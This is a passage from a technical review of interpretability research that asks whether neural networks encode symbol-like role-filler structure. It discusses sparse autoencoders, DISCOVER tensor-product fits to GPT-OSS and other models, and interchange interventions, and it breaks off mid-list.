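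An atomic code with one unit for dogs-as-object would also produce a steep rise, so a steep rise is not evidence of reusable parts. A slow rise is ambiguous too. A network might store one clean feature along a direction that involves 1,000 neurons equally. If those neurons also carry other features, each neuron alone will look like a weak cue.

For this reason, researchers often run the test on the features of a sparse autoencoder, which may match the network's own features better than neurons do. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested an autoencoder with about 65,000 features, trained on Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B. On a benchmark with 113 datasets, average accuracy was 76% with the single best feature and 80% with five. On an older benchmark with only five datasets, it was 72% with one feature and 85% with five. A single feature therefore identifies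 many concepts fairly well, but with 65,000 to choose from, one may match a concept by chance.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder processes an activation vector h in two steps, and a loss function scores the result:

1. The encoder computes a strength for each feature, z = ReLU(W h + c), where W and c are learned. Most strengths are zero.
2. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction dⱼ, which has length one, by its strength and adds up the results: ĥ = b + Σ zⱼ dⱼ.
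3. The loss is ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zⱼ. The first part penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features or using them strongly.

Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

A sparse autoencoder's decoder can only produce a sum of directions, so the autoencoder describes any activations in that form, whatever their structure. It can't record that "cats" as subject and "cats" as object share a part. Finding many features, such as Zhang and McCoy's separate feature for each word in each role, is therefore not evidence that a model lacks reusable parts.

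The penalty can even hide reusable parts that the network simply adds together. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that if colour and shape often occur together, an autoencoder can use fewer active features by learning "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle". Suppose an image network has 10 colour vectors and 10 shape vectors, all perpendicular and of length one, and represents each object as a colour plus a shape. An autoencoder with 20 features can describe a red triangle as 1 × red + 1 × triangle, for a penalty of 2. With 100 features, it can have a separate direction for every coloured shape. A red triangle is then 1.41 × red-triangle, for a penalty of 1.41. Both descriptions are exact, so training favours the second, and the researcher finds 100 features in a network that has 20 parts.

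An autoencoder may not find the parts of a representation even when those parts are known. Zhang and McCoy trained ordinary autoencoders on their sentence vectors and compared the features with a list of known concepts. The autoencoders reconstructed the vectors well, but their features matched the concepts less closely than the features of autoencoders trained with the right labels.

A plain sum of features may also leave something out. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, added a component that uses weighted sums of an autoencoder's features, and products of pairs of features, to help reconstruct the activations of the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. When Claflin trained the two together, the reconstruction error was 41.3% lower than with an autoencoder alone. This is weak evidence that features interact, because the weighted sums alone reduced the error that reconstruction causes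 in the model's predictions by 50.9%, compared with 51.9% when the products were included.

Even if activations are sums of features, the effects of those features need not add up. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that later layers can make two features reinforce or suppress each other. An experimenter who knows the effect of changing each feature alone therefore can't assume that changing both will produce the sum of those effects.

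### What happens as the dictionary grows

The researcher chooses how many features an autoencoder may have, and the features change with that choice. A broad feature in a small dictionary can split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. It can also remain but stop responding to some of the things it would be expected to cover, which is called feature absorption. For example, a feature for animals might stop responding to cats once the dictionary has a separate feature for cats. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* also reports, from earlier work, that many features can be approximated as sums of a few more basic ones, another sign that they aren't basic units.

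A count such as "100,000 features in this layer" therefore describes the autoencoder at least as much as the network. It can't be compared with the vocabulary and set of roles that a symbol-like code needs.

Peng and colleagues think that feature splitting is partly temporary. They found that about 70% of the features in a 4,096-entry dictionary recur in every larger one. They also looked for features at each level of three hierarchies: word prefixes, places and species. In some cases, a broad feature became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then returned at larger sizes. Recovery at every level was best with 65,536 or 131,072 features. When they trained autoencoders on five different collections of text, any two shared 26–59% of their features. For principal component analysis, the overlap was mostly zero and never more than 15%.

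These results make it hard to dismiss the features as accidents of dictionary size, but they depend on allowing the right number of active features. In the coloured-shape example, combined features lose their advantage if the autoencoder can use two features per image without penalty. With a real network, nobody knows the right number in advance. Counting the recurring features also gives only a minimum, about 2,900 for the 4,096-entry dictionaries.

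### Do trained features beat random ones?

An autoencoder that has found a network's real features should do much better than one with random features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), after an experiment on artificial data whose real features they knew.

The artificial data was built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths, and some features were much more common than others, as in real networks. Four designs of autoencoder were trained on this data, each with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time, and all four explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 43%.

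This is a hard test. The earlier estimate for random directions puts the error from interference in each feature's reading at about √19/√100, or 0.44, compared with 0.26 for the real language model in the next experiment. But difficulty doesn't fully explain the failure. When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design recovered only three and still explained 67% of the variance. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features.

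For real activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, they compared trained autoencoders with three partly random ones. The first had fixed random directions. The second could adjust its directions but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The third had a fixed random encoder, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. Each autoencoder had 73,728 features.

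The standard tests used included one for interpretability and one for causal editing. In the interpretability test, one language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. In the causal editing test, the experimenter transfers feature strengths from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak there.

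The best random baselines came close to the trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probes limited to one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But no single baseline achieved all of this, as the results for one design show:

| Test | Trained | Fixed random directions | Directions kept near random | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
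| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probe with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Probe with five features | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The baseline that matched trained autoencoders at editing was the least random. It required each direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so the learned part could be up to 0.6 times the direction's length. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which limits the learned part to 0.31 times the length, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

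Across two layers of Gemma and one of the language model Llama-3-8B, trained autoencoders scored significantly better than baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons using one-feature probes and 20 of 30 using causal editing. So training has some effect, but these tests barely detect it. On Llama, a baseline that explained none of the variance scored 0.49 for editing, compared with 0.53 for the trained version, probably because half of the score is for leaving other facts unchanged, which an edit that does nothing will always do. Chanin calculates that on the older probing benchmark, a difference between two single runs with one-feature probes is reliable only if it is at least 0.035, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. On two other benchmarks in Chanin's audit, autoencoders scored worse the longer they trained.

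Korznikov and colleagues fairly describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders. The results still remove one argument for either structure, because an interpretable feature that supports a clean edit may not be a unit of the network's code.

### Which features come back?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had already raised a similar problem by randomising the network instead of the autoencoder. They found that autoencoders fitted to untrained transformers had about as many interpretable features as those fitted to trained ones. In a blog post, *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga replies that the problem is more likely to lie in the automatic explanations than in the autoencoders.

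A reproducibility test supports this reply. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. On an untrained GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed, even though features could still score high on interpretability.

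The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words, and removing them did much less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Their individual directions changed from run to run, but the subspace they covered stayed much the same, so they were not pure noise. The team reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions. When 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane, each learned feature for that plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the features for the other 80 reappeared almost every time. If a network packs many fillers for one role into a small subspace, an autoencoder might likewise find the subspace but not the individual fillers. Nobody has shown that the unstable features in GPT-2 arise that way.

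Stability also depends on the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples of Gemma-2-2B activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. They counted two features as the same only if both their encoder and decoder directions matched closely. By this standard, 2% of features matched with 5 million tokens and 29% with 50 million. Yet the smaller-sample autoencoders reconstructed activations nearly as well as the full version, and one-feature probes did about as well at every size. An autoencoder can therefore do well on benchmarks while many of its individual features would still change with more data.

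Reproducibility is a better test than interpretability, but it can't distinguish atomic features from reusable parts. In the coloured-shape example, every run with 100 features could find the same "red triangle" because the same penalty favours it each time.

Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed as practical tools. Kantamneni (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found no way of adding them to ordinary probes that consistently improved results. *Position* (2025), a defence of the method, replies that such failures concern concepts the researcher already has in mind, and that autoencoders are strong at finding unknown ones. That seems the right use for them here, since a list of features can suggest fillers and roles to look for, and other tests can then show whether the network reuses those fillers and roles.

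### Forcing activations into discrete codes

Some researchers look for symbols more directly, with a probe that must turn each activation into one. The usual method, vector quantisation, learns a codebook of K vectors e₁ to e_K and replaces each activation z with the number of the nearest one:

s = the k for which ‖z − eₖ‖ is smallest

Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, applied this to V-JEPA 2, a video model that learns to predict the hidden parts of a video in its own latent space rather than in pixels. Such models are candidates for "world models", which capture how physical scenes behave. Liu kept the model frozen, trained an eight-entry codebook on its activations without the action labels, and compared pairs of human actions chosen to differ mainly in grasp angle, object shape or motion timing.

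The two actions in each comparison produced significantly different mixtures of symbols (p < 0.0001), but the differences were small. A symbol carried 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about which action the video showed. A choice between two actions contains at most one bit, so 3.6–11.7% is a fairer figure than Liu's 1.2–3.9%, which comes from dividing by 3 bits, the most that one symbol from a set of eight can carry.

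Liu argues that because the model is frozen, any symbolic structure in the codebook must come from the model and not from the probe. This is true of the information, since the codebook can't add knowledge about grasping to the activations, but not of the discreteness, since the formula returns a whole number for any vector. Rounding temperatures to the nearest ten degrees also produces symbols, and January and July would have significantly different mixtures of them, even though temperature is continuous. In Liu's results, the actions shared most of their symbols, and Liu describes the differences between them as graded, which is evidence against discrete categories.

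Liu uses random Gaussian noise as a baseline for the statistics. This helps show whether the symbols carry information about the action, but a test of discreteness needs a continuous baseline that carries the same information. One could generate smooth artificial data that matches the activations' mean and covariance for each action, quantise it the same way, and compare the errors as the codebook grows.

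If one-dimensional values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared error with K codes is 1/(12K²), so doubling K divides the error by four. If there are only eight possible values, the error falls to zero at eight codes. Real activations would be noisier, but a sharp bend in the plot of error against K, which evenly spread values don't produce, would be evidence of clusters.

Clusters could still come from the videos, because opening a jar and throwing a ball are already separate actions. The experimenter would need to vary something gradually, such as the angle of a grasp, and see whether the activations change smoothly or jump. Liu leaves this kind of direct manipulation to later work. Running the same videos through an untrained copy of the model would show whether any jumps depend on training.

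Jumps in the activations would not show how later layers treat those jumps. Testing that requires an intervention like Gupta and colleagues' on the weekdays. V-JEPA 2 predicts latent vectors instead of words, so researchers would measure how the intervention changes its prediction for the hidden part of the video.

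## Can a symbolic formula replace a network's own representations?

Probes, autoencoders and codebooks extract something from a network's activations, whereas DISCOVER, the method that McCoy and colleagues use, builds a whole activation vector from a formula of roles and fillers. It then puts that vector into the network in place of the real one. If the network still answers correctly, the formula has captured the information required for that answer.

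### Reversing a list

Their running example is a small network that reverses lists of one to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. An encoder reads the letters one at a time and compresses them into a single vector of 64 numbers. A decoder then writes the reversed list using only that vector, so the vector must record the letters and their order. The team trained ten copies of this network, and all ten reversed every list in a test set not used in training.

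DISCOVER then takes four steps:

1. Choose the fillers and roles. The fillers here are the letters, and the roles are a guess about how the network records position.
2. Write a tensor product formula with an adjustable vector for each filler and each role, plus the adjustable W and b that transform the result.
3. Adjust all these numbers until the formula's output for each training list is as close as possible to the encoder's vector. The network itself stays fixed.
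4. Give the decoder the formula's output for new lists, and count how often it writes the entire reversed list correctly.

The encoder plays no part in the last step, because the formula computes its vector directly from the letters and their roles. The choice of roles therefore matters a great deal. The team tried five schemes, which label the letters of Q M Z C like this:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Number of roles |
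|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth | 6 |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | 0 before, 3 after | 1 before, 2 after | 2 before, 1 after | 3 before, 0 after | 21 |
| Wickelroles | between the start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and the end | 729 |
| Bag-of-words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

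With bidirectional roles, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time for all ten networks. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, but left-to-right roles did poorly. This makes sense for reversal, because a symbol's position from the right is its position in the output. For example, Z is third from the left in both Q M Z and Q M Z C, but the network has to write it first in one case and second in the other.

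Wickelroles identify a letter by its neighbours. There are 729 of them, compared with 21 bidirectional roles, so they give the formula far more numbers to adjust. They still did worse, so having more numbers to adjust doesn't by itself produce a good fit.

The bag-of-words scheme is the null hypothesis. It gives every letter the same role, so Q M Z and Z M Q get the same vector, as they would in a network that stored the letters but not their order. Such a network couldn't reverse lists, so the scheme was bound to fail here. But it fitted fairly well when the team trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the input order doesn't matter.

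The team repeated the test with four network designs and three tasks: copying, reversing, and interleaving letters from the two ends of the list. With bidirectional roles, accuracy averaged over 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations and 97.3% in the other. Zhang and McCoy got 99.97% with recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists of six numbers. Their formula explained only 94% of the variance in the activations, so the decoders evidently depended little on the remaining 6%.

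### From lists to language models

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector for the full stop. They guessed that it would sum up the sentence because the full stop is the first token after all the words. To check this, they trained separate decoders to reconstruct the sentence from that vector alone. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoders made no mistakes with any of seven language models, at any of the five layers tested. They usually reconstructed over 85% of noun lists exactly, and over 50% of sentences with more varied grammar.

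The team then gave these decoders vectors from the formula. The decoders again reproduced the simple sentences perfectly when the roles were subject, verb and object. With bidirectional roles, they reproduced the lists about as well as they had from the models' own vectors.

For the more varied sentences, bidirectional roles worked much better than grammatical ones, even when the team trained new decoders to write out the sentence's grammatical structure instead of its words. At the full stop, these models seem to store a word more as "third from the start and fifth from the end" than as "the object", so the reusable parts of a code need not be grammatical roles.

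Because these decoders are new networks, their success doesn't show that the language models use this structure. The team's largest experiment addressed this with GPT-OSS-20b, a language model whose parameters OpenAI has published. The six tasks were arithmetic such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, making sentences passive, changing their tense, and turning them into questions.

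McCoy and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS's vectors for every token of the question, in all 25 layers, leaving only those for the fixed instructions and worked examples unchanged. GPT-OSS then generated its answer from the substitutes. In the scheme that worked best, each token's vector encodes that token and all the earlier ones, and each role specifies two positions. For example, in "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" encodes "spy" in the role "subject noun, within the vector for the object noun".

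With these roles, accuracy was within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own on every task. Accuracy was lower when each vector contained only its own token, which suggests that the real vectors combine information from several words.

The largest gap was in arithmetic, plausibly because the formula adds up a separate vector for each number. It therefore can't contain a feature for the product of two numbers, such as the −18 in 7 + −6 × 3. If GPT-OSS normally works out part of the product while reading the question, the replacement would erase that work, and the model would have to redo it while writing the answer.

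### Changing one part

If a vector is a sum of role-filler pairs, subtracting one pair and adding another should change one part of the input and leave the rest alone. To turn Q M Z into Q M U, the edit is:

new vector = network's vector for Q M Z − formula's vector for Z in third place + formula's vector for U in third place

This starts from the network's own vector, including any variation that the formula misses. In the small networks, such edits worked almost every time.

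GPT-OSS is harder to edit because the vectors for later tokens also contain information about earlier ones. To change "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet", the team edited the vectors for "spy" and every token after it, in every layer. They tried 31 types of edit, 100 times each. On average, the model answered as if it had read the edited input 90.3% of the time.

Some of these edits replaced a filler. For instance, changing the 3 to an 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits moved a filler to a new role. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the team can subtract "polite" as the object's adjective and add it as the subject's adjective, and GPT-OSS should then process the input as "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In the tense-changing task, moves from object to subject worked for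 98.0% of adjectives, 95.8% of relative clauses and 89.2% of prepositional phrases.

Moving a word is better evidence of structure than replacing one. When the team edited only the word's own vectors, replacing it generally worked almost as well as before, perhaps because this is much like typing a different word, but moving it worked far less well. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly in one place but spread information about structure across many tokens.

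The moves might still only have changed a word's place in the line. To find out, the team compared pairs of edits like these, both of which move "popular" from fifth place to eighth:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

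If GPT-OSS tracked only word order, an edit calculated for one sentence would also work on the other. Edits worked 94–100% of the time on the sentences they were calculated for. Swapped edits worked at most 7% of the time in 12 of 16 cases, but 38–61% of the time in the other four. So GPT-OSS is sensitive to grammatical structure, though word order may still play some part.

### Combinations left out of the fit

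A network with atomic features could pass every test so far. Subtracting "Z in third place" and adding "U in third place" would still work, and the formula can imitate such a code if its filler and role vectors have enough dimensions. For the noun lists, the formula used 300 dimensions for each of the 300 nouns and 100 for each of the 12 roles, enough to give all 3,600 combinations unrelated vectors.

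The held-out combination test can distinguish the two codes. In the letter experiments, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without any lists that had A in first place, B in second, C in third, and so on up to F in sixth, although the network had trained on all these combinations. As in the Othello example, the formula can calculate the missing vectors from other lists only if the network's code has reusable parts.

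To see how well guessing could do, take the list A M C D Q W, which has three unseen pairs: A in first place, C in third and D in fourth. Suppose the decoder can tell that A, C and D are in the list but not where they go. It can place M, Q and W, which leaves three letters for three places. There are 3! = 6 ways to arrange them, and only one is right. With n unseen pairs, the best possible accuracy is 1/n!:

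| Unseen pairs | Best accuracy without reusable parts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.8% |

Holding out one letter-place pair tests nothing, because the one remaining letter must go in the one empty place. With more unseen pairs, the baseline favors atomic features by assuming that the missing letters are known, which a formula fitted without those features' vectors would probably not convey.

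The team checked the test on two encoders whose codes they knew. One used tensor products of random vectors, and the other used an atomic code, with a separate random vector for every letter in every position. They froze both encoders and trained decoders to copy lists from them, with over 99% accuracy for each. When they fitted the formula to every letter-position pair, it matched both codes well, which confirms that a good fit alone doesn't demonstrate reusable parts. When they left pairs out, the formula predicted the tensor product code well but failed completely on the atomic code.

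Among the trained networks, 11 of the 12 small-network combinations scored well above the baseline when there were several unseen pairs, although some results varied a lot between runs. All seven language models also passed with end-of-sentence vectors from their middle layers, but some first-layer vectors did no better than the baseline. GPT-OSS passed on five of its six tasks.

These successes often depended on a penalty that pushes unneeded dimensions of the filler and role vectors to zero, which makes the formula less likely to store each pair separately. In tuning runs on three language models, the penalty raised accuracy with five unseen pairs from 0% to between 86% and 90%. The team chose the penalty's strength using different pairs from the final test, so the successes look genuine. But because success can depend on the penalty, a failure may come from a badly fitted formula rather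 than an atomic code.

Arithmetic in GPT-OSS was one of the two failures. In the tuning runs, the formula scored 43% with two unseen numbers, below the 50% baseline. A fair baseline would be higher than 50%, because swapping two numbers that are multiplied together doesn't change the answer. However, the fit also used less information, because the team left out three of the ten digits in each position, a much larger share than for the nouns. It is unclear whether GPT-OSS has one code for "3" wherever it appears in a calculation.

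The other failure, the interleaving Transformer, is stranger because its formula predicted the unseen pairs for B and E perfectly in the tuning runs, then failed on those for A, C, D and F in the main test. The team had used no penalty for this network because the tuning runs were already perfect, and the lack of one may have contributed to the failure. Whatever the cause, success on one set of held-out pairs doesn't guarantee success on others.

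The two networks with known codes were also extreme cases. A trained network might share parts between some pairs but not others, or store atomic features alongside role-filler pairs, as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge. A score above the baseline is good evidence of some sharing, but nobody has worked out how much sharing a given score implies.

### How far the results reach

All these results rely on roles that the experimenters supplied. In GPT-OSS's arithmetic problems, a role can specify that a digit belongs to the second number, that it is negative, and which operators have appeared so far, so someone has already analysed the expression before the formula turns it into a vector. Unsuitable roles do fail, but DISCOVER only tests a proposed structure and doesn't find one. A 2020 version learned its own roles for recurrent networks, but nobody has yet done this for the language-model experiments.

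The best scheme for GPT-OSS also needs many roles, 185 for arithmetic and 3,771 for the Python task, because an item gets a different role in the vector of each later token. The held-out test shows that fillers keep the same code across roles, but not that "subject, within the vector for the verb" shares anything with "subject, within the vector for the object". The fillers may therefore be reusable parts while the roles are partly a long list of separate items.

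A rich formula can also fit a simpler code. If a network recorded only how far each letter was from the left, bidirectional roles would still fit perfectly, because the formula could assign the same vector to all roles that share a left-hand position. The roles that fit may therefore include distinctions that are absent from the network's code. McCoy and colleagues accept this, since they claim only that the networks have some role-filler structure. To identify which structure a network has, a researcher would have to simplify the roles until accuracy dropped.

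The tasks are narrow too. A short program could do any of them perfectly, whereas ordinary language also depends on idiom, context and matters of degree. A formula can also preserve the answers to one kind of question while losing information the network needs for others.

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, suggests that the answer may also depend on which part of the latent space one examines. The study used sentences in which a person's role varied independently of word order and grammatical construction. Linear probes identified the roles almost perfectly from the full activations of three language models, even for words left out of the probes' training. But when the probes were restricted to a small subspace whose directions correspond to words the model might say, they did worse than on a random subspace of the same size. Earlier work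 had nevertheless found that swapping concepts in this subspace changes what a model does.

Tensor products allow both results. In the earlier example with cats and dogs, one way of reading the table gives the same vector for both sentences, while other ways recover who is chasing whom. To a researcher who used only the first, the network would appear to store a bag of words.

Networks often fail to recombine parts, as in the earlier case of "hedgehog", and this is the hardest fact to reconcile with the idea that the parts are reusable. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks compose vectors only for combinations that appeared in training. The held-out results are compatible with this, because all the held-out combinations had appeared in the networks' training. But if the suggestion is right, the parts would not explain systematicity in the way Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, since a network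 that had the parts for one sentence might still be unable to handle another sentence made of the same parts.

### Three readings

**Eliminativism** holds that theories of intelligence can do without symbols, which are at best a rough description of what networks and brains do. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (2026), a blog essay, makes a strong case for this view from mathematics, where symbols ought to matter most. People learn formal reasoning with effort, use written symbols as tools, and still make mistakes. In some experiments, adults who have just learned something new follow the systematic pattern only 70–90% of the time, and professional mathematicians publish flawed proofs. Mathematicians also rely on intuition to decide which of many valid steps to try.

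The essay argues that AI has moved in the same direction. Google DeepMind's 2024 system for the International Mathematical Olympiad reasoned in Lean, a formal language, and reached silver-medal level after people translated the problems for it. A 2025 system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold-medal level. In 2026, a general-purpose language model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for almost 90 years.

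This is good evidence that mathematical ability involves more than applying formal rules. It is much weaker evidence about latent space, because a model could choose its next step by intuition while storing the equation it is solving as roles and fillers. An eliminativist can reply that lists and syllogisms are the cases where a symbolic approximation should work best.

**Implementationalism**, Fodor and Pylyshyn's position, holds that a network can match symbolic behaviour only by implementing a symbol system. The best evidence for it here is from the small networks, where the formula could replace the encoder with almost no errors and often predicted unseen pairs nearly perfectly. Implementationalists would attribute any remaining errors to flaws in the hardware. But DISCOVER examines only representations. A symbol system also needs rules that operate on the parts of those representations,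 and these experiments don't show how GPT-OSS gets from the premises of a syllogism to its conclusion.

**Limitivism**, which Smolensky proposed in 1988, holds that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice. McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, favor this view. They note that edits to GPT-OSS usually, but not always, work. They also found that decoders trained on the language models' own end-of-sentence vectors often did better with the formula's vectors than with the real ones. For GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder reconstructed 71% of the more varied sentences from the real vectors and 96% from the formula's. The researchers conclude that the real vectors contain an imperfect version of the structure that the formula expresses exactly.

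The decoders seem to have learned to rely on this structure. But the formula has an advantage because it takes the words and their positions directly from the sentence, so it can restore details that the real vector has lost. An implementationalist could also accept the result and treat the imperfections as noise.

Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, takes a similar middle position, arguing that the design of language models allows both discrete and continuous representations and that training on language uses both. If so, the deviations from the formula should be useful, perhaps because they help a model combine grammar with looser associations between words. McCoy and colleagues consider this likely but haven't tested it.

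They also leave open whether networks approach the limit as training, network size or numerical precision increases, or as noise decreases. This makes limitivism hard to refute. A researcher could make it more testable by repeating the same edits on increasingly large models, or on one model at successive stages of training, to see whether accuracy keeps rising towards 100%.

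## Do interventions show that a network computes with variables?

DISCOVER examines a network's representations but not the steps that use them. A symbolic program for the chase problem would store "dogs" in a variable for the object and look up that variable to answer. To test whether a network does something similar, researchers change the part of its activations that seems to hold the variable, then check whether the output changes as the program's would.

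### Swapping a variable between two inputs

The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changes to the algorithm's variables and the matching changes to the network's activations always have matching results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

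L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is a change to the network. ω maps i to the matching change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Making change i, running the network and translating the result with τ must give the same values as making the matching change to the algorithm and running it.

In one of their examples, an algorithm takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, then answers "yes" if both checks gave the same result. A small network does the same task. Its first four units are ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃). The first two are both zero only when x₁ and x₂ match, so together they hold the result of the first check. The other two hold the result of the second.

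An experimenter can test this with an interchange intervention, another name for activation patching. Here it copies the first two units from one run (the source) into another (the target):

| Run | Input | Four units | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | match | differ | no |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | differ | match | no |
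| Target with the source's first two units | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | differ | differ | yes |

Both original answers were "no", so the swap can't have worked by copying the source's answer. It must have changed something that the network combines with the second check.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. A score of 50% can be meaningless because, when the source and target inputs have the same value for the variable, the algorithm predicts no change, and a swap that does nothing counts as correct.

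### Finding a variable that no neuron holds

Networks usually spread a variable over many neurons. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) describes a small recurrent network in which two of the 20 neurons closely followed a running count. Swapping both neurons produced the predicted output only 40% of the time.

Distributed alignment search, a method that Atticus Geiger and others developed, looks for directions instead of neurons. It learns a rotation Q that turns the activations so that the variable occupies a few coordinates of its own. The swap is then:

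new h = Q⁻¹( (1 − D) Q h_target + D Q h_source )

D is a table of ones and zeros that selects the variable's coordinates. The formula rotates both activations, takes the selected coordinates from the source and the rest from the target, and rotates the result back.

Suppose a network has two neurons and stores a count along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a second variable along (−0.8, 0.6). The target has a count of 2 and a second variable of 1, so its activations are (0.4, 2.2). The source has a count of 5 and a second variable of −1, so its activations are (3.8, 3.4). Replacing only the target's count with the source's gives (2.2, 4.6), which changes both neurons. Copying only the first neuron's activation from the source would give (3.8, 2.2), which changes the count to about 4 and the second variable to about −1.7.

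The experimenter chooses an algorithm and how many coordinates each variable gets. The method then keeps the network fixed and adjusts Q until the network's outputs after many swaps match the algorithm's. Grant and colleagues trained Q on 10,000 swaps and tested it on new ones. They counted a swap as correct only if every later token was right.

### Counting without number words

Their networks received between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens, then a trigger token, and had to produce as many response tokens as demonstration tokens before stopping. No token stood for a number. All the analysed networks were over 99% accurate.

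The researchers compared two programs. The first, Up-Down, keeps one count that rises during the demonstration and falls during the response, and a "phase" variable that records which part of the task is under way. The second, Up-Up, counts demonstrations and responses separately and stops when the counts are equal. In recurrent networks whose demonstration and response tokens were different, the rotation method fitted Up-Down better. This is good evidence that the networks learned a single count and reused it in both halves of the task.

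But the count was not fully discrete, which is why Grant and colleagues call these variables "symbol-like". The accuracy of swaps fell fairly smoothly as the numbers got larger or farther apart. People show similar effects when they compare numbers. Practice could partly explain the pattern in networks, because a network that counts to 15 also passes through 3, so small counts are more common in training. Large counts were also rarer in the swaps used to fit the rotation.

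When the same token served for both demonstration and response, the rotation no longer fitted either program well. The researchers then tried a more flexible linear map, which can stretch the activations and doesn't have to keep the variables perpendicular. In one type of recurrent network, accuracy rose above 95% for both Up-Down and Up-Up. This is possible because the count in Up-Down can be calculated as demonstrations minus responses. The flexible map did worse on a third program, with accuracies of 72% and 89% on the two tasks, so it couldn't fit every program equally well. But the results didn't show which of the first two programs the network used.

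Two-layer transformers solved the same task without storing a running count. When the researchers replaced the first layer's entire output at the current token with one from another sequence, the network's behavior did not change 96% of the time. The network recomputed the count at every step by adding up the earlier tokens, with each demonstration token counting as +1 and each response token as −1. In a one-layer version trained on a simpler task, adding one more token's contribution to this sum moved the stopping point as predicted every time.

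This is because attention in one layer can use only what the previous layer computed, so a running total that passes from token to token needs a new layer for every step, and two layers can't count to 20 that way. The transformers instead compute a weighted sum, as in a correlational code, but their answers are exact because each token's contribution is reliable. The same behaviour therefore came from two different algorithms, only one of which stores a count.

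### Three kinds of attention head

Larger language models may use variables to work out abstract rules. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave models two examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and asked them to finish a third. The tokens were random, so associations between them could not help. Llama-3.1 70B, the main model in the study, was right 95% of the time.

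The researchers proposed that the model does this in three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within each example and mark the last one as a repeat of A or of B, whatever the token is.
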